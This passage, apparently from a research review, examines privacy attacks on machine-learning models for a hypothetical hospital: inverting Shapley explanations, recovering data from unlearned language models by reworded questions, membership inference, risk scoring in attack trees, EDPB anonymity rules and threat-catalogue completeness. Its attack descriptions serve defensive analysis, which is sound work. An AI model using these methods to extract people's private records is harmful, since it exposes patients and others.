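- The developer publishes a simplified model that explains the original.

Switching off explanations blocks only the first of these completely. Limiting queries doesn't help a patient whose report someone has intercepted or shared.

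Explanations can also expose data that was never used for training. A common type of explanation, the Shapley value, gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction. For a simple linear model, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of feature i)

Here wᵢ is the model's weight for the feature and xᵢ is the person's private value. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can rearrange the formula:

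xᵢ = average of feature i + φᵢ / wᵢ

If the average age is 50, the weight is 2 and the Shapley value is 30, the patient is 65. For more complex models, an attacker can submit inputs, learn how the explanations relate to those inputs and apply that to another person's report. Researchers have done this with commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Methods that prevent a model from memorising training records would not stop this attack, because the private data is in the explanation.

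The 2019 guidance partly covers this threat. One of its review questions is whether the model returns confidence scores or other direct output that someone could record, and an analyst could reasonably count explanations as such output. But the query limit it proposes is a weak defence when each answer reveals so much. In one test on handwritten digits, an attacker needed only 10 queries to build a copy of a model with 95 per cent accuracy when the queries returned gradients, compared with 1,000 when they returned only labels.

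The evidence is thinner for inversion than for copying models. Only four of the 25 studies concern inversion or attribute inference, and research on language models is sparse. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that many studies both added explanations and changed the attack method, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

### Data that survives unlearning

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain records, usually without training it again. A hospital might use one when a patient withdraws consent. *TRACE* (2026) presents an attack on unlearning and cites a 2024 inversion attack on it, as well as a 2025 study that extracted data even after exact unlearning.

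Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested four unlearning methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They trained a small Llama model on questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, then tried to make it forget two of them. A standard measure, Forget Quality, compares the result with a model that never learned about those two authors. Three methods scored above 0.91 out of 1, and the fourth scored 0.77.

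They then had another language model reword the 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles and revise the attempts that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each response contained. By this measure, 73 to 84 per cent of the attacks succeeded after unlearning, compared with 87.5 per cent before.

Those rates are probably too high. Any score above 0.2 counted as a success, and the judge gave 0.74 to a response that named the wrong occupation for both of an author's parents. When a person checked ten responses, the judge's decision was right for seven. Gupta and colleagues did not report the attack's success rate on a model that had never learned about the two authors, which would have shown how often plausible guesses pass as leaks.

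The study's main example has the same weakness. After unlearning, a model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of a fictitious author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti, but it could have guessed this from the surname. In a better example, a model named the prize the same author had won, in the exact words of the training answer. Some of the information clearly survived, but we can't tell from the study how much.

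*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also found that unlearned facts could be recovered, often more easily through indirect questions that require the model to combine several facts. A hospital that tested its model with only direct questions about a patient could therefore wrongly conclude that the unlearning had worked.

Unlearning can create a new leak, because some methods train the model to refuse questions about the removed data. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attacker who finds out what the developer removed by looking for the questions that the model refuses most strongly. At the hospital, an unusually firm refusal to discuss one patient could reveal that the patient's record had been in the training data and that someone had asked for its removal.

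The LINDDUN extension lists the difficulty of erasing personal data from a trained model. That entry should make analysts doubt a claim that the data has been erased, but it does not cover the possibility that the removal itself could identify the patient.

### Do catalogues anticipate attacks?

None of the specific entries in the table described an attack before it had been demonstrated. The 2019 guidance came four years after the face attack and two years after the first well-known membership inference attack. *ATLAS* added leakage from language models three years after the GPT-2 extraction.

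The LINDDUN extension's clearest success followed the same pattern. Liao and colleagues cite Janus, a 2024 attack, in their entry for an attacker who fine-tunes a supplier's model. The entry also covers the route used in the later experiments with novels, so an analyst who followed it would have checked the right service.

This delay results largely from how people build catalogues. Liao and colleagues started from published papers and a case study, and Marshall and colleagues cite research for most of their attacks. Both approaches keep out speculative threats, but they also leave out attacks that nobody has published. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of threats to generative AI will remain "a moving target".

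Broad questions have stayed useful longer than specific entries. A reviewer in 2019 who asked whether each way of querying a system could disclose training data would have had a reason to examine explanations and output filters, years before most of the attacks on them. But a reviewer who did not realise that a blocked answer can confirm a guess would probably have answered "no" for output filters. Specific entries can supply that knowledge, but only after someone has discovered it.

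A team that relies on a catalogue should therefore check the catalogue's date and search the past few years of research for attacks on each component the team uses. For the hospital, these components are the model, deduplication method, output filter and unlearning method.

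## How should measured extraction rates change a threat model's risk scores?

A threat model shows that a route to the training data exists, while an extraction experiment measures how often one attack worked on particular data with particular access. Analysts can replace a guessed probability in the threat model with the measured rate if both numbers describe the same thing.

### Replacing the guess in the hospital's tree

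In the hospital's attack tree, the analysts guessed a probability of 0.3 that the model had memorised the patient's record. If they change only that value, which they can call m, the chance that an attacker gets the record is:

total risk = 0.673m + 0.01(1 − m) ≈ 0.01 + 0.66m

Here 0.673 and 0.01 are the tree's chances of success with and without memorisation.

| Value of m | Where it comes from | Total risk | Likeliest single route |
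|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2, greedy decoding, exact matches | 0.014 | Stealing the notes |
| 0.01 | A round figure for ordinary text | 0.017 | Stealing the notes |
| 0.026 | The same passages, sampling, up to five edits | 0.027 | Querying the model |
| 0.3 | The analysts' guess | 0.21 | Querying the model |
| 0.9 | Heavily repeated text, such as *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | Querying the model |

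When m is 0.01, stealing the notes is more likely to work (0.01) than querying the model (0.0045) or stealing its weights (0.004), so the hospital should probably secure its database first. Querying becomes the route most likely to work once m passes about 0.022. The two OLMo 2 figures fall on either side of that threshold, although they come from the same model and passages, so the way researchers count an extraction can change which route the hospital protects first.

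The analysts also need to check what each measured rate assumes. The OLMo 2 researchers prompted the model with the real opening of each passage, so the tree still needs its separate step for the attacker knowing how the record begins. If the researchers counted passages with only a 0.1 per cent chance of extraction per sample, an attacker would need about 3,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of extracting such a passage. At 100 queries a day, that would take a month, so the tree's 0.9 probability of sending enough queries might be too high.

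Someone with the weights has no such limit and can try longer openings or further fine-tuning. A single value of m may therefore be too low for attacks using stolen weights, even if it is right for attacks using queries. The hospital can also get better evidence than the Wikipedia results by running the test itself, since it holds both the model and the notes.

### The average patient and a particular patient

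Suppose staff have copied 1 per cent of the records into many letters and reports, and the model has memorised each of those records with a probability of 0.9. For every other record, the probability is 0.001. The average probability across all records is about 0.01, which gives a total risk of 0.017.

In this hospital, the risk is 0.61 for patients with the repeated records and about 0.011 for everyone else. With 10,000 patients, the average of 0.017 would understate the risk for 100 people whose records an attacker would probably get. The hospital should therefore score heavily repeated records separately and test as many of them as it can.

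### The case that published attacks overstate the risk

A measured rate can also be too high, because researchers often test attacks in conditions that favour the attacker. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that most attacks on training data are less effective in the real world than the literature suggests.

In Domingo-Ferrer's example of membership inference, Alice wants to know whether a model's training data included her neighbour Neil. She knows a few facts about him and discovers that the data contained a record matching them. If the training data covers only part of the population, the record might belong to someone else who fits, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data covers everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was in it. She might still learn his income, but only if all the matching records show similar incomes.

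This argument is weaker when the attacker knows more. If the facts the attacker knows fit nobody else in the population, a matching record must be Neil's, even if the training data covers only a tenth of that population. Data on every local patient with a certain illness is also complete for that group, but Alice may not know that Neil is ill. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals a diagnosis when everyone in the training data has the disease.

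The same paper argues that reconstruction attacks require too much computation, because an attacker who tests candidates for membership needs a separate test for each possible record. With 64 bits of unknown information, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities. That is too many to test one by one, but an attacker who extracts text from a language model doesn't need to, because the model generates the most likely continuations.

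Domingo-Ferrer also points out that an attacker without the training data cannot objectively confirm a reconstruction. This is a serious problem for faces, where even researchers disagree about which reconstructions succeeded. It is less serious for text recovered from training updates, because the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues checks each candidate sentence against the gradients.

The paper concludes that defences that greatly reduce accuracy may often be unnecessary. But it also cites evidence that membership inference, which is barely more accurate than guessing on the pre-training data of large language models, works far better on their fine-tuning data. The hospital fine-tuned its model on patient notes, so it should not be very reassured by results for pre-training data.

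### Base rates

An attacker also needs to know how far to trust a positive result. This depends on the base rate π, the share of the candidates who really were in the training data:

share of positives that are correct = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack detects, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags as members. The table shows how an attack with a TPR of 10 per cent and an FPR of 0.1 per cent would perform on 10,000 people.

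| Members among the 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Researchers usually test with equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the top row. An attacker who checked a whole town against the hospital's model would face a base rate closer to the bottom row's, or below it. A receptionist who has seen a neighbour in the hospital's waiting room would have a much higher base rate for that one person. The analysts should therefore choose a base rate for each attacker rather than one for the whole threat model.

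### Testing the attack on better-trained models

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested how far a leading attack depends on favourable conditions. In LiRA, the attacker trains many "shadow" models similar to the target, half of them with the record in question and half without it. The attacker notes the confidence p that each one gives to the record's correct label and converts it to a score:

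s = log(p / (1 − p))

The scores form two roughly bell-shaped curves, one for the models trained with the record and one for those trained without it. The attacker calculates the target model's score and compares how likely that score is under each curve.

Earlier tests of LiRA attacked models that were far more confident on their training data than on new data. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues added common measures against overfitting, such as randomly altering the training images. They also tried transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other images. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, at an FPR of 0.1 per cent. The last column applies the base-rate formula to those results.

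| Training | Loss on new images ÷ loss on training images | Accuracy on new images | TPR | Correct positives at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 71 | 93.6% | 10.3% | 51% |
| Measures against overfitting | 1.9 | 94.1% | 2.7% | 22% |
| The same measures and transfer learning | 1.4 | 97.0% | 0.5% | 5% |

The better-trained models leaked less and were more accurate, so a developer would have good reason to use this training even without the privacy benefit. The reduction in leakage was smaller on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, where the true-positive rate fell from 15.8 to 2.4 per cent.

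Even these figures overstate what an attacker can achieve, because they are based on a decision threshold that gives exactly the intended FPR. Setting that threshold requires labelled results from the target model, which an outsider normally lacks. The researchers therefore also set thresholds from the shadow models alone, aiming for an FPR of 0.001 per cent. On the CIFAR-10 models with measures against overfitting, the actual FPR averaged 0.033 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent, an average of 67 per cent of positives were correct, compared with 95 per cent for the original models.

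Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, reviewed 13 published attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They looked for evidence that each attack worked on a model that did not overfit and was nearly as accurate as the best available, that at least 95 per cent of the attack's positives would be correct at a base rate of 10 per cent, and that the attack required reasonable resources. Only 16 combinations met the 95 per cent standard, and none met all the requirements.

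Some of those failures reflect missing information or strict rules rather than weak attacks. For 24 combinations, the original papers did not report enough to judge overfitting. The rules also classed an attack as computationally demanding if it needed two or more extra models, whatever their size. One attack on a classifier of handwritten digits failed only because it needed 50 extra models, although small digit classifiers take little compute to train.

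Domingo-Ferrer is an author of all three critiques, so they are not independent. Both 2026 papers study classifiers, and Jebreel and colleagues leave generative models to future work in their review. These results are a good reason to lower a membership inference score copied from tests on overconfident classifiers, but they do not provide a value of m for the hospital's language model.

### What a low average can hide

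Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, give evidence for both sides. They found that a common way of testing attacks makes models look more vulnerable than they are. Researchers usually draw the training sets for all their shadow models from one fixed pool of records. These sets overlap, so the models differ from one another less than they would if each had fresh data:

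measured variance ≈ true variance × (1 − size of training set / size of pool)

If each training set contains half the pool, the measured variance can be half the true value. LiRA's two curves then look too narrow and overlap too little. For example, if the true chance that an attack scores a model trained with the record higher than one trained without it is 84 per cent, this error could raise the measured figure to 92 per cent.

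However, averages can also make an exposed person look safe. Jälkö and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aerni and colleagues in which the average TPR was 4 per cent at an FPR of 0.1 per cent, while the TPR for an individual record reached 99.9 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a positive result would be correct about 29 per cent of the time with the average TPR but 91 per cent of the time for the exposed record, so the low base rate would do little to protect that person.

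A record's risk also depends on the rest of the training data. A 90-year-old stands out in records from a student clinic but not in records from a care home. The usual test averages a record's risk over many different training sets. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) instead trained every model on the actual training set, except that they replaced the target record with another one in half the models. Otherwise, they varied only the random starting point of training.

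Guépin and colleagues applied both tests to a program that generates synthetic census records. The usual test rated as low-risk 94 per cent of the records that the fixed-data test rated high-risk. For an image classifier, it missed 40 per cent. When the attacker also knew the rest of the training set, the average chance of scoring a model trained with the record above one trained without it rose from 60 to 79 per cent. The hospital should therefore test with the data it actually used, and consider what its staff already know about that data.

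Chance also affects which records an attack flags. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeated their procedure 12 times with different random seeds. Of all the records that LiRA flagged at least once, only 7.6 per cent were flagged in all 12 runs. This makes it hard for a hospital to choose a small group of patients to protect, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a patient exposed by the one model the hospital releases. The overall ranking of records by risk was steadier, with a correlation of about 0.83 between runs, so the hospital could use it to choose a larger group for extra protection.

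Failed attacks should reduce a risk score, but not to zero. Suppose the hospital tests 300 randomly chosen records and extracts none. If 1 per cent of all its records were extractable, a sample of 300 would still miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The analysts should therefore enter an upper limit of about 0.01. Among 10,000 patients, that limit still allows for about 100 exposed records.

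The limit also applies only to the attack the hospital tried. A better search raised the measured leakage from one defended face classifier more than sixfold, and a similar improvement could make the hospital's result out of date. The analysts should record the attack, the attacker's access, the number of queries and the date beside each score.

### When regulators treat a model as anonymous

In the European Union, the likelihood of extraction can decide whether data protection law applies to a model at all, because the General Data Protection Regulation does not cover anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the national data protection authorities, addressed this in December 2024 after a request from the Irish authority. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities should judge each model trained on personal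 data individually. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- the likelihood that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, intentionally or not.

In the hospital's tree, direct extraction corresponds to the route through the weights, and the other likelihood corresponds to the route through queries. The relevant figure here is the chance that at least one of these two routes through the model works, which is 0.67m, or about 0.007 when m is 0.01 and 0.60 when m is 0.9. The tree's total is unsuitable because it also includes theft of the stored notes, which is a separate security problem.

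The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". Authorities must consider the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and the available technology. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. Because the condition applies to every person, an average of 0.007 would not help the hospital if the figure for 1 per cent of its patients was 0.60. The words "intentionally or not" also cover accidental leaks, such as the personnel chatbot's.

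When an organisation claims its model is anonymous, the EDPB asks authorities to look for the threat model and risk assessments behind the organisation's privacy measures, and for reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. Passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If an authority cannot confirm that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the organisation has failed its duty of accountability.

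The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) add detail on several of the disputed points. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The hospital's analysts would therefore need a separate assessment for each party that might get access to the model, much as they would in an attacker-centred analysis.

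On reliability, the EDPB partly accepts the base-rate argument. An attack can count even if it succeeds against only one person. The attacker needn't be certain of the result, but must be confident enough to single that person out and treat them differently. For example, the EDPB does not count an attack in which someone infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation and gets one right, but can only guess which one.

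This standard is more flexible than the 95 per cent that Jebreel and colleagues require in their review. If an attack flags 20 people and is right about 10 of them, an insurer might still charge all 20 more. The exception for guesses would also be unlikely to cover the exposed record in the study by Aerni and colleagues, because an attacker who uses shadow models can see how far apart the two curves are for each record and so can tell which results to trust.

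For inferences about a person, the draft describes comparing results produced with and without that person's record. If the inference works equally well both ways, it comes from knowledge about the population.

The EDPB also warns organisations against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, partly because motives change and people can identify someone by accident. A contract that forbids the clinics to extract records would not count as a legal prohibition, and could only supplement technical measures. AI agents are also likely to make it quicker and cheaper to run attacks and collect the background information needed for them. The EDPB recommends periodically reassessing the likelihood of identifying someone, because anonymous data becomes personal again if that likelihood is no longer insignificant.

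## How complete is a list of threats produced by these methods?

When researchers first measured how well people use STRIDE, the average team found only 36 per cent of the threats that applied to its system. Most of the threats it did report were correct, so a reader of its list would have had little reason to suspect how much was missing. Two measures capture this difference:

precision = correct threats reported / all threats reported

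recall = correct threats reported / all applicable threats

A hospital can check the precision of the analysts' list by reviewing each threat on it. To calculate recall, it would need a complete list of threats to compare with, which would make the analysts' work unnecessary.

### Ten student teams

For *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (2013), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen gave final-year master's students the design of a system for publishing digital newspapers. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. Each team drew a data flow diagram of all or part of the system and applied STRIDE with its published threat trees, which took about 25 hours on average. Two experts decided which leaves of the trees applied, then marked each report against them. In the third year, another 16 students in four teams analysed a version that already had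 login and access controls.

The ten teams' average precision was 0.81 and their average recall was 0.36. The four later teams did slightly worse, with 0.76 and 0.31.

Results varied widely among the ten teams. One found 53 of 55 applicable threats, and another found 8 of 60. The first team's result raised the average, and a typical team found only about a quarter. The first team had also drawn the smallest diagram, with seven elements, but across all the teams the number of correct threats was not related to diagram size or time spent. A company therefore can't judge how complete a list is from the hours its analysts worked.

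Information disclosure and denial of service accounted for most of the missing threats. Scandariato and colleagues looked for specific threats in these two categories that the teams repeatedly missed, but found none. They suspected that the number of entries overwhelmed the students, since the information disclosure trees have up to 16 leaves. This is a concern for training data because STRIDE classifies extraction and inversion as information disclosure.

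The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and discussions at their final exams gave the same impression, although nobody asked them to estimate their own recall. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them.

### Testing LINDDUN

*Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology* (Wuyts, Scandariato and Joosen, 2014) evaluated LINDDUN in three studies. *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* (Wuyts, 2015) describes the studies in more detail. In the first, three computing students and five experienced auditors formed three teams and analysed either a health records system or a smart electricity grid. They had 13 hours, including time spent preparing presentations. In the second, 54 students worked in pairs on the detailed design of a smart grid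 they knew from earlier coursework.

The third study compared LINDDUN with privacy experts who did not use it. The study had no single answer key, so its results need separate discussion.

Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated an earlier experiment with 45 students, most of them in pairs. Some checked each element in a diagram of a home monitoring system, and others checked each interaction.

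| Study | Participants | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE, first two years | 41 students in 10 teams | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| STRIDE, third year | 16 students in 4 teams | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| LINDDUN, first study | 8 people in 3 teams | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| LINDDUN, second study | 54 students in 27 pairs | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| STRIDE replication, by element | Students in 12 teams | 0.40 | Not measured |
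| STRIDE replication, by interaction | Students in 10 teams | 0.43 | Not measured |

Precision in the replication was also below the 0.62 and 0.58 of the original experiment. This was partly because Mbaka and Tuma marked strictly, counting a threat as wrong if the students had not described it properly. They marked 63 threats from one team as incorrect.

In the second LINDDUN study, Wuyts asked the students how complete they thought their lists were. About 58 per cent thought they had found between half and three-quarters of the threats, and 29 per cent thought they had found more. The students actually found 56 per cent on average, which is within the range most of them chose, although Wuyts concludes that they tended to overestimate their performance. More worryingly, 73 per cent were convinced that they had found all the important threats. Many of the threats they missed concerned spoofing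 or information disclosure, which can be very important.

### Two teams of professionals

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed seven industry participants, one of them a trainee, as they analysed an app that updates the software in vehicles. Three used ordinary STRIDE, which identifies threats and then ranks them. The other four used eSTRIDE, which marks the most valuable assets on the diagram and then concentrates on threats to them. Each team had six hours.

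| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats written down | 27 | 13 | |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Correct high-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Neither team reported a threat that was definitely wrong, but 15 of the STRIDE team's threats were too vague to judge, such as a bare statement that someone could hack the phone. The STRIDE team also missed half of the high-priority threats that the other team found, so the students' belief that they had found everything important would be risky even for professionals. Each method had only one team, so the difference could come from the people rather than the method. Tuma and colleagues did not measure recall.

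Participants in these studies analysed newspapers, health records, electricity meters, vehicles and home sensors, but no AI systems. The published threat trees are a reasonable guide to the systems they analysed. Nobody has shown what recall the same people would achieve on the personnel chatbot, where they would also need to know that a model can memorise its training data.

### Threats that the answer key lacks

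Recall also has a narrower meaning in these studies than it seems. The experts in the STRIDE study built their answer key from the leaves of the threat trees, so they could not count a threat as missed if the trees did not contain it. They would even have penalised a team for finding such a threat, because a correct answer had to match a leaf. The LINDDUN students were marked under a similar rule.

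Suppose that a catalogue contains a share c of all the threats that apply to a system, and that analysts find a share r of those. If they find nothing outside the catalogue, then:

share of all applicable threats found = r × c

The studies measured r, which does not indicate the size of c. Even analysts with perfect recall (r = 1) would find only the share c. For example, if a hospital had used STRIDE's original trees, its analysts could have found every applicable leaf without considering memorisation.

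Of these studies, only the third LINDDUN study gives some idea of c. Three privacy researchers unfamiliar with LINDDUN each spent about a week analysing the smart grid. Separately, two people who knew LINDDUN well, including one of its inventors, applied it as thoroughly as they could and found 22 threats. The privacy researchers found 13 threats that were not on that list and missed 11 that were. LINDDUN therefore covered 22 of the 35 known threats, or 63 per cent.

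If that figure held for the students who analysed the same grid, their average recall of 0.56 would mean that they found about 35 per cent of the known threats. Their share of all threats may be lower, because the 35 known threats are only those that five people found between them.

All three researchers named a threat that LINDDUN lacked, the inference of further facts from data that might already be anonymous. An attacker does something similar with a trained model, although the researchers were concerned with electricity data. Wuyts later revised the trees to fill this gap and others. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how complete LINDDUN is today, but it shows that some analysts must work without a catalogue if a test is to find the catalogue's gaps.

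### Attacks in combination

A catalogue can also contain every individual attack and still leave out what an attacker gains by combining them. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied four attacks on image classifiers: membership inference, attribute inference, property inference and adversarial examples. Property inference estimates the make-up of the whole training set, such as the share of images that show animals. Adversarial examples are images with small changes that make the classifier give a wrong answer.

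They found four combinations in which one attack helped another. The table shows the accuracy of each on one type of classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection.

| Main attack | Helped by | Alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Property inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Membership inference, using similar data | Adversarial examples | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Property inference | Adversarial examples | 89.0% | 96.0% |
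| Membership inference, using some of the training data | Property inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

The second combination works because training images tend to need a different amount of change than other images before the classifier gets them wrong. The attacker measures that amount for each image and uses it as extra evidence of membership.

The largest gain in the table is misleading. Attribute inference alone did no better than a coin toss on this classifier, because the attacker had trained the attack on unbalanced data. On another type of classifier, the same combination raised accuracy only from 91.1 to 92.9 per cent.

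A more serious result came from an attack with white-box access to a classifier of photographs of places. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, membership inference alone detected 0.1 per cent of the training images, which is no better than guessing, but it detected 49 per cent when combined with adversarial examples. A hospital that had tested only membership inference without adversarial examples would have scored this threat very low.

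These figures probably overstate the risk for well-trained models. The classifier in the table correctly classified about 90 per cent of its training images but only 68 per cent of new ones, and such overfitting makes membership inference easier. The experiments did not include extraction or model inversion, so the size of any similar gain for those attacks is unknown.

An attack tree can include such a combination, but the method does not prompt analysts to look for one. An AND node would not fit, because membership inference works without adversarial examples, though less well. The analysts would have to add the combined attack as a separate branch with its own probability, which they can do only if they already know that one attack helps the other.

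### Too many combinations to list

Checking every combination of attack techniques by hand isn't realistic. The 21 techniques that Bitton and colleagues list can form 420 ordered pairs and 7,980 ordered sequences of three. The students in the STRIDE study averaged 33 minutes per correct threat. At that rate, the pairs would take 231 hours and the sequences of three about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Analysts could quickly dismiss many combinations as pointless, but they would still have to choose which ones deserved attention.

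Software that generates attack graphs is much faster, but it would miss attacks that use adversarial examples to help with membership inference unless someone had written a rule for them.

Even when threats are considered singly, there can be too many to examine. The diagrams in the first two years of the STRIDE study had about 14 elements on average, and a full list would have contained 214 threats. Scandariato and colleagues estimated that one analyst would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest. The teams therefore used a shortcut called reduction, in which analysts examine one of several similar elements and apply the result to the rest.

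Reduction saves a lot of repetition, but two similar-looking arrows can carry very different risks. In the personnel chatbot's diagram, both the employee's question and the chatbot's answer are data flows that an eavesdropper could intercept. An analyst who examined only the question and assumed the same threats applied to the answer would miss extraction.

### Assumptions that remove threats

Analysts also shorten their lists by making assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined 96 threat models of an online service that produces documents such as invoices and payslips. Students made 91 of the models and security experts made the other five. The models contained 682 threats and 640 written assumptions. The participants used assumptions mostly to exclude threats they considered less relevant.

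Excluding threats by assumption can be a sensible way to use limited time. If the hospital assumes that the cloud firm training its model is trustworthy, its analysts can concentrate on the clinics. But the assumption removes gradient inversion by the firm's staff from the list, and a reader who sees only the list won't know that anyone considered it. The study covers only assumptions that people wrote down. In the vehicle study, the STRIDE team agreed on some assumptions that it never recorded.

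A list of threats can also become incomplete when a new attack undermines a reasonable assumption behind it, even if the system has not changed. For example, the 2026 attack by Shrikanth and colleagues undermined the assumption that participants in federated learning cannot recover one another's sentences.

Van Landuyt and Joosen describe a template by Shostack that could help. It records what would happen if each assumption were wrong and who is responsible for following it up. This only works if someone returns to the record. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. They agreed that threat models need regular reassessment, but they seldom revisited their own, and the system documentation they worked from was often out of date.

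### Deciding when to stop

The Dutch organisations generally had no strict criteria for finishing an analysis. Sessions usually ended when nobody could think of another threat or when the team had covered every element. Neither is good evidence that the list is complete. The STRIDE team in the vehicle study finished about an hour early but missed four high-priority threats that the other team found.

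Comparing two teams' lists can give a rough idea of how much remains. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The STRIDE team found 6 of the eSTRIDE team's 13 threats, or 46 per cent. If it had also found 46 per cent of all the threats, its own 12 would imply a total of:

12 × 13 / 6 = 26

Together, the teams found 19 different threats, so about seven would remain.

The calculation assumes that the teams searched independently and that all threats were equally easy to find, but neither is quite true. Obvious threats appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, while eSTRIDE steers its users away from minor threats that the other team might report, which makes it too high. The estimate also leaves out any attack that neither team could have recognised. A small overlap is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap may only show that both teams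 used the same catalogue.

### The case for listing threats anyway

An incomplete list can still be worth the time it takes. STRIDE takes 33 minutes per correct threat, not counting the write-up, so it is a fairly quick way to find ordinary flaws. These flaws matter for training data too, because when the hospital's model has memorised very little, an attacker is most likely to get the patient notes by stealing the stored copies.

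Using STRIDE may also improve the security requirements people write afterwards. Before using the method, all four third-year teams in the STRIDE study wrote requirements for login and access control but neglected the rules for logging in. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess passwords, secure transmission of login details and sessions that expire. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation because there were few teams and no comparison group.

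In the Dutch interviews, practitioners said that threat modelling made developers more aware of security and made penetration tests easier to prepare. They also described a ransomware attack that failed because of a threat model made before the organisation bought the system. These favourable accounts come from people whose jobs involve threat modelling, but Verreydt and colleagues also recorded many complaints from the same people.

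Writing assumptions down also lets other people challenge them. Journalists use SecureDrop to receive documents from anonymous sources, and its developers publish the assumptions its security depends on. If the hospital did the same for its model, an outside researcher could point out an assumption that no longer held.

Catalogues can help experts as well as beginners. In the smart grid comparison, the thorough LINDDUN analysis included 11 threats that none of the three privacy researchers had found. Wuyts recommends that experts do their own analysis first and then use LINDDUN to look for gaps, which also reduces the risk that the catalogue will narrow their thinking.

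The best argument that a catalogue can keep up with AI comes from the 2026 extension of LINDDUN, which needed no new characteristics when Liao and colleagues tried it on an assistant with several AI agents. But the assistant is only one system, however many threats they found in it. Suppose that half of all new AI systems would reveal a gap in the trees. A single test would still find no gap half the time. If n systems, chosen at random, reveal no gaps, the highest share of systems with gaps that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is:

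1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Systems tested without finding a gap | Share of systems that could still have one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even 59 such results would be weaker evidence if they all came from the same team, because a team that wrote a broad characteristic can probably fit an unfamiliar threat into it. A comparison with outside experts, as in the smart grid study, would be a much stronger test than another case from that team.

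## Can a mathematical guarantee cover attacks that nobody has listed?

Differential privacy can cover unlisted attacks because it limits how much any one record affects the trained model, whatever an attacker does with that model. The limit applies only to what the model learns in training, and it can be too loose to protect a secret that is easy to guess. Tightening the limit makes the model less accurate.

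### The inequality

Suppose M is a training procedure that involves some randomness, and D and D′ are two training sets that differ in one record. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, give the standard definition. M is ε-differentially private if this holds for every such pair and every set E of possible models:

Pr(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ E)

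With ε = 0, the record makes no difference. With ε = 1, it can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 8, about 3,000 times as likely. Methods for training large models usually satisfy a slightly weaker version of this guarantee, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

To see why this holds against any attack, suppose someone has the hospital's model and a method for working out a patient's diagnosis from it. Let E be the set of models from which that method gives the right answer. The inequality applies to any set of models, including E, so the method works at most e^ε times as often as it would if the hospital had trained on someone else's record instead. The argument doesn't depend on how the method works, how much computing power the attacker has or what else the attacker knows. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification,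 Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, call this property post-processing, meaning that no further calculation on the model can weaken the guarantee.

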